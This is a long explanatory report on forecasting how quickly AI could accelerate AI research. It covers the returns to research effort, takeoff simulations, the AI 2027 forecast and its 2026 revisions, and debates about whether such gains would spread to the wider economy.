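Some tests also stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, have risen from about 2% to nearly 94%, and flaws in the test leave little room for them to go higher. An index that includes many such tests will rise more slowly than models' abilities unless its makers keep adding harder tests.

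Productivity surveys that ask about people's usual projects miss work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were worth less than four years of a person's time, though, since Anthropic had chosen not to spend that time on them.

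In its May review, METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much research could accelerate before AI automates all of it. Anthropic had written in its July card that Claude was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and METR estimated the doubling only a few months later. Research can therefore speed up a lot while people still direct the work.

For these reasons, an overall pace three times the old one is believable. A tenfold pace would be easy to see in the scores, because Anthropic's models would have gained ten years' worth of progress in a year instead of the two or so they actually gained.

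### How to see a large speed-up begin

Toner and colleagues sort the indicators to track into measures of general AI ability, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs of how far companies have automated their own research. Workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid automation or a plateau, and each camp interpreted the evidence through its own assumptions about how research works. The first camp can see a rise in AI-written code as the start of a feedback loop, while the second can see it as similar to the arrival of a better programming language. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

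Chan and colleagues propose two indicators that an explosion in AI progress has begun: the extent of automation, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of progress, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. To judge in advance whether one is likely, they would ask companies how they divide spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. They also want evidence on whether compute, data, long training runs or hard-to-automate tasks hold progress back. Whether the present gains can sustain themselves depends on the same facts.

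The share of work done by AI is limited as a warning sign because it cannot exceed 100%. Claude already writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, so that figure has little room to rise even if research accelerates tenfold. The share of work at level 5, with no person involved, is still zero, and a clear rise there would be a stronger sign of an approaching change. Algorithmic efficiency is the measure closest to what forecasters want to know, but it lags because developers have to train and test the models first.

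Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report such indicators in a standard form to governments and outside auditors. Each company now chooses its own measures. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That can't be compared with Anthropic's 80% or OpenAI's 3.1 workdays. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

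Faster research would also make released models a worse guide to companies' most advanced models. Companies use new models internally before selling them, and Toner and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if research accelerates. With a six-month delay, public models would be behind by as much progress as used to take a year if research ran twice as fast, and five years if it ran ten times as fast.

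## Would the speed-up grow, hold or fade?

When better AI speeds up AI research, the next improvement arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. Progress could keep accelerating this way, but good ideas also tend to get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more researchers over time. Companies cannot hire people fast enough to offset this for long, but they might be able to add AI researchers fast enough, because each software improvement lets them run more or better ones on the same chips.

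Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought on software intelligence explosions, imagine a company with a fixed stock of chips and one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two copies need three months to write the six, and four copies need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

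If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take two months, one and a half months and a little over one month. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the equations give infinitely many doublings within eight months. Something the equations leave out must slow the doublings before then.

### The returns to research effort

Forecasters describe this balance with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the company that slows down, cumulative effort eventually has to triple for each doubling of software efficiency, so r is about 0.63. In the company that speeds up, it has to grow by only half for each doubling, so r is about 1.7.

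A short derivation shows how r controls the pace. Let S be the quality of software and R the total research effort so far, with both equal to 1 on the day AI takes over all the research. By the definition of r,

S = R^r

The growth rate of S is therefore r times the growth rate of R. After full automation, the same chips run S times as many researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to S, and R grows at a rate proportional to S/R. Since R = S^(1/r), the pace of progress compared with the first day is

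pace = S^((r − 1)/r)

If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the pace falls as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and above 1 it rises. The table gives illustrative results for several values of r and includes only the acceleration after the first day.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Software improvement needed for a pace 10 times higher | Software improvement needed for a pace 100 times higher |
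|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1 | The same | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 million times | 10^12 times |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3,200 times | 10 million times |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 130 times | 17,000 times |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 32 times | 1,000 times |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough for a hundredfold speed-up. Published central estimates include both 1.2 and 1.9, and reaching that speed-up would take 60 million times as much software improvement at 1.2 as at 1.9.

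Full automation would probably also speed up software progress immediately. If the initial speed-up were eightfold, progress would have to accelerate another 12.5-fold to become a hundred times faster. That would require software to become about 3.8 million times better if r is 1.2, or about 200 times better if r is 1.9.

### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth of the human workforce that produced them. Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared that record with the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6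 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and improvements that give models new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought that including each could as much as double r, so their best guess was 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers' stock of chips was growing fast. To account for a fixed stock of chips, they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, which includes both fading and accelerating progress.

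Newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI, gives the values as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Language models are the most relevant field and the only one whose range lies wholly above 1, but Chan and colleagues warn that growing compute probably inflates all such estimates.

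They also give reasons why the estimates could err in the other direction. Most estimates ignore gains from better tools and later training. The formula also counts a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can equal one genius. Another problem is that the estimates measure how efficiently a company can train a model, while the number of AI researchers it can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running.

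### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Their version of the model separates two exponents that together make up r. One is λ, the exponent that sets the parallelisation penalty. The other is β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. The pace then rises with software as

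pace = S^(λ − β)

Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of software makes progress 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, at which software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The pace reaches ten times today's after 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

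The equation leaves out the time it takes to run an experiment or train a model, so it is a poor guide to a hundredfold pace. Carried further, the same calculation gives a hundredfold pace after 17 doublings, less than two months after the tenfold pace, and an infinite pace about 19 months after the start. At a hundred times today's pace, AI researchers would have to double the efficiency of training every 33 hours.

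The 17-month figure also depends on the λ of 1.40, which means there is no parallelisation penalty. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses a λ of 0.6. With that value and r still at 1.39, the exponent drops to about 0.17, and reaching a tenfold pace takes about 20 doublings and three years. λ has a large effect on how soon any acceleration would be noticeable, although r determines whether it happens.

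### How much better can software get?

Software cannot improve without limit on a fixed stock of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away the limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. They take a person's learning up to adulthood to require about 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will require about 10^28. Training could then become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They allow for a hundredfold error in either direction.

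They also think that AI could learn much more efficiently than people do. The largest factor in their estimate is how little data the brain gets for its size. The brain has around 10^14 connections but processes only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. The Chinchilla recipe would give a language model about 20 tokens for each parameter. If the recipe applied to brains, a model that saw more data could match a person with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. They put the gain at 10 to 100,000 times, since the brain may follow different rules. Smaller factors include better teaching material, learning rules that biology cannot use, and AI copies that share what they know directly.

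Multiplying these guesses puts the limit 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. The estimate is mostly guesswork, as they acknowledge, and the gains would be far larger than any on record. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 on its basic prediction task by a factor of about 700 since 2019, a little under three orders of magnitude.

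Davidson and Houlden cite the sceptics Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. After one order of magnitude, progress would be about 1.5 times faster than on the first day if r is 1.2, and three times faster if r is 1.9. If the sceptics are right, nearly all of any large speed-up would have to come from the initial jump.

If Davidson and Houlden's estimates are right, a hundredfold overall speed-up from software alone could last for weeks but not for a year, even under the more generous limits. Hardware and software progress together have recently multiplied effective compute by about ten each year. At a hundred times that rate, AI would cover 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of their range, in about 40 days, and 16 in about 58 days.

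### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden combine these uncertainties in a simulation. They draw random values for the initial jump in software progress, for r and for the distance to the limit, and then let software improve while the chips stay fixed. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

The initial jump ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. It is the effect of giving each human researcher 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Several methods gave higher figures. For example, in a simple formula with equal weights for labour and compute, the extra copies speed up progress 2.8 times and the extra thinking speed 5.5 times, or about 15 times together. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI will already have found the easiest improvements.

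Their median r is 1.2, and they reach it through a chain of corrections:

1. They start with 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition.
2. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training.
4. They cut it to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for ideas that work only on larger hardware.
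6. They cut it to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by 2030.

The corrections nearly cancel out, so the result depends on judgments that are each hard to check. Without the doubling in the second step, the final estimate would be 0.6 and progress would fade. The range they use is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6. If values are drawn from it evenly on a logarithmic scale, 58% are above 1. Their figure of about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump therefore comes directly from the range they chose.

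The results show how often the simulation fits at least three or ten years of overall AI progress, at the recent pace, into a short time. The last column of the table illustrates what would happen if the initial speed-up lasted with no feedback.

| Progress achieved | Time taken | Simulation | Initial jump held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | Up to 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth | Up to 1 year | 18% | 17% |
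| At least 3 years' worth | Up to 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth | Up to 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the feedback loop makes almost no difference to the odds. It speeds up progress in some draws and slows it in others, so the one-year results depend mainly on the assumed jump. Feedback matters much more over shorter periods, since without it no draw could fit ten years of progress into four months.

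Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times unless some radically new approach to AI appears. Thirty years of progress in one year would need about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, nearly twice their most generous limit.

The same results allow a hundredfold increase in thinking speed. Six years of progress would bring a millionfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that this could mean a thousand times more copies, each thinking four times faster and considerably more capable. On that guess, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed would end with 30 million at 120 times human speed.

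Two assumptions make the simulation hard to interpret. It holds hardware fixed, which leaves out progress from new chips. It also sets ρ to zero, so a fixed stock of chips never caps the pace. With ρ below zero, progress would slow once research came close to the cap, even if r started above 1, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

### How long does each cycle take?

In the equations so far, every gain improves the research at once. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy the better system before it can help. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and his paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that it determines whether growth can run away to infinity.

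If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite gain, so AI cannot become infinitely capable by that date, however large the gains are. Its growth can still be faster than exponential. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires trips to keep getting shorter quickly enough. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many trips fit into two years. If they instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit.

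Ord does not think anybody in the field expects infinite growth, and he treats such results as a sign that the equations will stop describing reality at some point. His argument is more useful as a check on how high the pace could go. At a hundredfold pace, each three-month generation would have to bring 25 years' worth of progress, or 25 orders of magnitude, which is far beyond the estimated limits. At a tenfold pace, each three-month generation would have to bring a gain of about 300-fold, and a few such gains would fit within the limits.

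Ord lists several loops, including better chips, more efficient training, further training of a finished model and changes to the software around it, and not all of them involve a new training run. A company could repeat the last loop much faster than the others, but it would have to keep finding large gains there without a new model. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulation in which developers use part of each gain to shorten training runs. They still found that three years of progress in one year is likely and ten years of progress in one year is unlikely.

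The growth of the workforce could stop as well. Trammell argues that a field can usefully employ only so many researchers at once. Suppose a company reaches that point when software is doubling every two weeks, about ten times today's pace. With Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01, each later doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. The next three would take about four, eight and sixteen weeks, and the speed-up would be gone by the time software was about ten times better. The company could delay this by using its efficiency gains to make the same researchers faster or cleverer, but Chan and colleagues accept that hardware can run only so fast and that some problems have to be solved in sequence. Economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

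### More copies or more skills

A single number for software does not distinguish between running more copies of an AI and giving it new skills. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

His October 2026 model therefore tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company gets much more work done on automated tasks, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so the AI workforce never grows. Progress accelerates by itself only if both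 improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the rate.

Tadepalli estimates r separately for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 when both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale. For capability, he uses METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete. From the lengths of METR's 96 timed tasks, he calculates that each time this maximum length doubles, AI automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, which gives an r of 3.45.

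Tadepalli's uncertainty is large. In 200,000 random draws, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

The capability result deserves less trust than the efficiency result. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it. But choosing a research direction can be hard even when it takes only an hour, and AI has improved least at this kind of work. Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop an explosion even where his model allows one.

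If he is right that efficiency is the bottleneck and that r is 1.07, progress would accelerate without outside help. That would count as an explosion in his sense, but the acceleration would be so slow that software would need to improve by about 31 orders of magnitude for the pace to rise a hundredfold.

Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs together. The next table shows why, using four published rates. The third column divides each rate by his figure for staff growth, on a logarithmic scale. The fourth illustrates a case where compute and labour contributed equally to past progress, compute grew 3.3-fold a year, and only labour grows from now on.

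| Software progress a year | What the rate describes | r if labour explains all past progress | r if compute explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Training of small models | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Training of leading models, and close to Tadepalli's baseline | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | All software, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 | 1.1 |

If compute accounts for half of software progress, software must have been improving about eightfold a year for r to reach 1. Only Epoch AI's best guess is that high, and its interval is very wide. These figures leave out Davidson and Houlden's correction for more capable researchers, which would double r. With that correction and Epoch AI's rate, r would be about 2.2 even with fixed chips.

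### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring how strong the loop is now. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, the answer depends on multiplying three quantities:

- how much faster software improves when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
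- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, they calculate that this happens only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents launched. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but it would have to become about four times as productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

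Nine percent is 60% of the threshold, and a loop can speed up research a good deal without reaching it. In their model, if strengths stay constant and the supply of chips and people grows steadily, a loop of strength x eventually makes software improve 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would without AI help. At a strength of 0.6, that is 2.5 times, close to the 2.4-fold gain in software progress that METR's estimate for Anthropic implied. The match may be a coincidence, but a loop below the threshold can produce a speed-up that large, so a large measured speed-up does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. A steady hundredfold speed-up would require a strength of 0.99. Above 1, the pace keeps rising until some limit stops it.

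The 9% is a rough figure that relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity, which tend to be too high. It also averages over a period in which the tools improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also expect progress to come in spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two steps that each use half of the compute, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of its chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion for months and then fade.

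More chips could keep a weak software loop going. Better AI earns money that pays for more hardware, and AI can also help design that hardware. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model networks of such loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*. In their model, as Chan and colleagues report it, growth could in principle explode if AI automates research on both software and hardware fast enough, even while some tasks remain hard to automate.

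In the simplest version that Cunningham and colleagues derive from this work, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 would sustain itself if the money AI earns added another 0.4 through chips and data. But companies have to sell AI services, order chips and wait for factories to make them before the economic loop can speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower and leave them out of their main calculation.

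## How would a hundredfold speed-up change the date of transformative AI?

The arrival date of transformative AI depends on when AI systems take over AI research and on how long the rest of the research takes after that. In its simplest form,

date of transformative AI = date of full automation + remaining work ÷ progress multiplier

Forecasters measure the remaining work in human-researcher years, the time people would need to finish it without AI. The multiplier shortens only the time this work takes. If full automation comes in 2032, a hundredfold speed-up that starts then cannot bring automation forward to 2028. Only smaller speed-ups before full automation, such as the one METR estimated at Anthropic, can do that.

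This illustrative table divides different amounts of remaining work by different multipliers, holding each multiplier constant. The amounts in the last three rows come from a forecast discussed below.

| Human-researcher years left | 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | 250 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 1 year | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 19 | 9.5 years | 1.9 years | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
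| 95 | 47.5 years | 9.5 years | 11 months | 4.5 months |
| 380 | 190 years | 38 years | 3.8 years | 18 months |

Each tenfold increase in the multiplier saves a tenth as much time as the one before. With 95 years of work left, going from 10 to 100 saves about eight and a half years, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves ten months. With ten years of work left, going from 10 to 100 saves less than a year. Some forecasters have moved their date for automation by more than that within a few months.

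### The remaining work in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method in April 2025 for the forecast behind *AI 2027*. They assumed that AI would reach the first of four milestones, the superhuman coder, in March 2027, and that training compute would not grow after that. A superhuman coder does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far ahead of the company's best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is of the median one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every mental task.

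| Stage | Human-researcher years, median | 80% interval | Multiplier, start to end | Median time in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

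The simulated times are shorter than you would get by dividing each stage's length by a fixed multiplier, because the multiplier rises during each stage. At a constant 250, the last stage would take four and a half months, but it takes two if the multiplier rises steadily to 2,000.

Each human-researcher year is a year of research with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. AI companies have been adding staff and chips quickly, so 95 human-researcher years would bring much less progress than 95 years at the recent pace.

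The intervals are so wide because changes in an early guess produce much larger changes in the later figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that companies would have done ten years' worth of research, at 2025 staffing, by the time AI matched their median researcher. They guessed that a superhuman AI researcher would take another five, which multiplies the total by 1.5. On their scale, the step from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table. If they had guessed one year instead of five, the same formula would give 2.3 years, and if they had guessed 25, it would give about 390. These are close to the ends of their interval.

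The last stage extends the formula further, and its interval runs from a few years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but taken literally, it means the stage would still take 500 years with a multiplier of 2,000. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Much of that spread comes from not knowing how much work is left, so a better estimate of the multiplier would not remove it.

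The multipliers are also guesses. To get the 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied the separate gains they expected from a superhuman researcher and got 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24. The agreement surprised them, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5, which came from their survey of eight friends. The method that gave 26 also relies on informal polls about how much research slows down with less compute. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60% of normal speed with a tenth of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies and extended it to 22% for a thirtieth of the chips. Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so they would make progress about seven times as fast (30 × 22%).

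A hundredfold speed-up depends most on the multiplier rising from 25 to 250. This step applies the survey's 3.25-fold gain for better choice of experiments twice more (3.25² is about 10), which takes AI beyond the best human researchers. If the gains stopped at the human maximum, the multiplier would stay near 25, and the last stage would take almost four years instead of two months.

### Why the dates moved

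The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a model that simulates the growth of chips, staff and AI abilities together. With Lifland's median settings, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to help less with research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had assumed that software gains do not get harder to find, so research that went twice as fast would stay twice as fast indefinitely. A calculation error had also made the early speed-ups too large. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, counting experiment compute added another, and updated estimates of AI's current abilities accounted for the rest.

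This revision changed the automation date more than it changed what happens after automation. In the median case, the new model has no runaway loop, because each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only the AI's research judgement improved. The model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer again, mainly because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his estimate of the task length needed for full automation of coding from three years to one.

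In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much faster AI makes coders. It assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coders worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the whole coding staff once the speed-up reached 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so this simple version gives a date of spring 2028. The AI Futures Project team also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. The update also began simulating the training runs needed before a software improvement can help, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower.

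| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI replaces the coding staff | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces the coding staff | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last two rows is harder to reach than the one in the first two, so the forecasts moved by more than the difference between the dates.

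The November change came five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from the report that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The whole team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

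They reached these dates by several routes:

- Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude does gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives February 2027.

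Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about its own staff, so one error could shift several of them together. The February date has a further weakness because it comes from filtering the runs of a model that gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance. Filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were unusual, but the low probability may mean that the structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

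Other observers have reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that people who took the companies' statements seriously should have moved their dates months earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions.

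The history of these forecasts suggests that their dates deserve limited trust. Within a year, the same small group moved its forecasts years later and then years earlier, each time for reasons that seemed good. The changes came mostly from new estimates of how much AI helps before full automation, when the multiplier is between 1 and 5, and none came from evidence about whether the multiplier later reaches 25 or 250.

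### Would an expert AI researcher be good at everything else?

AI can transform the economy only if it can do much more than AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland think many skills will carry over from AI research to other mental work. They estimate that extending AI's abilities to that work will take only about half as much progress as going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one.

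Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would keep raising their test scores without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure. He thinks AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise, and that companies lack the material it would need to practise most jobs.

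Programming is an exception because the internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself as well as a record of it. For most other tasks, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A language model can write well about how to win a board game such as Dominion and still play it badly. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also describes how engineers at Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, each spend about a week making a task that fixes one weakness seen in a leading model. This looks to Reed like piecemeal progress.

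Reed argues that even if AI systems learn to need far less data, as people do, that won't help where there are no data at all. He guesses that without the internet, bringing AI to its present level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. AI researchers could build simulations to practise in, but they would need a way to tell whether a simulation resembles the real thing. Reed notes that even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench test. Markets are harder still to simulate, since what customers want becomes known only when somebody offers them something.

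AI researchers might also invent a general method for learning on the job. Their AI could then learn a trade within hours of starting, instead of needing to know it in advance. Reed doubts that they could perfect such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

This reply is the hardest to dismiss. People learn jobs that evolution never prepared them for, so a general method of learning exists, and AI companies have plenty of varied problems to compare methods on, even if few come from politics or war. Reed's picture of a sealed data centre also fits today's companies poorly, because they serve customers all the time and can learn from much of that use, at least for office work done on a computer. His objection is strongest where feedback is slow or private, as in designing weapons for a war or running a large company. He suggests that AI companies might get such data by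 entering industries themselves, which would also take time.

How much practice companies get depends on whether they sell their best systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep AI that speeds up AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. Those who expected secrecy often cited the lead over competitors and the shortage of chips, while those who expected release cited the need for revenue. A company that held back its best system would speed up its own research but, if Reed is right, would slow the spread of that system's abilities to other kinds of work.

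Suppose 95 years of work remain, including two years of real-world practice that nobody can speed up. If the other 93 years of work go 10 times faster, the total falls to 11.3 years. At 100 times faster it falls to 2.9 years, and at 1,000 times faster to 2.1 years. Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speed-up therefore saves less than a year, because most of the remaining time is practice.

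### From capable AI to a changed economy

An AI that could do every job would still have to be put to work. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's argument that most of AI's value will come from wide use, not from research. Economists estimate that research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in what workers produce per hour. Most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. Erdil and Barnett add that research needs so many different abilities that AI may automate most ordinary work first.

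Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually lie outside research, but they expect research to unlock very large gains in ability first. They think companies will automate AI research early because doing so is profitable, they have the data, and the work is mental. Later events support that order, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies while most other jobs have changed much less. The 20% figure describes an economy in which research grew slowly, so it cannot be used to predict the effects of a sudden flood of research. It does suggest that new ideas raise output mainly after firms buy the machines and buildings needed to use them, which takes money and time.

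Clark calls this kind of delay an "Amdahl's Law" for the economy, and thinks it may be worst where digital work meets the physical world, as in drug trials. Within months of full automation, a hundredfold speed-up in AI research could therefore produce AI able to transform the economy, but the transformation itself could take years.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in general forecasting contests. The main question was whether AI would progress at three times its 2018–2024 pace during any two-year period before 2029.

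| Question | Specialists, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Below 0.5% |

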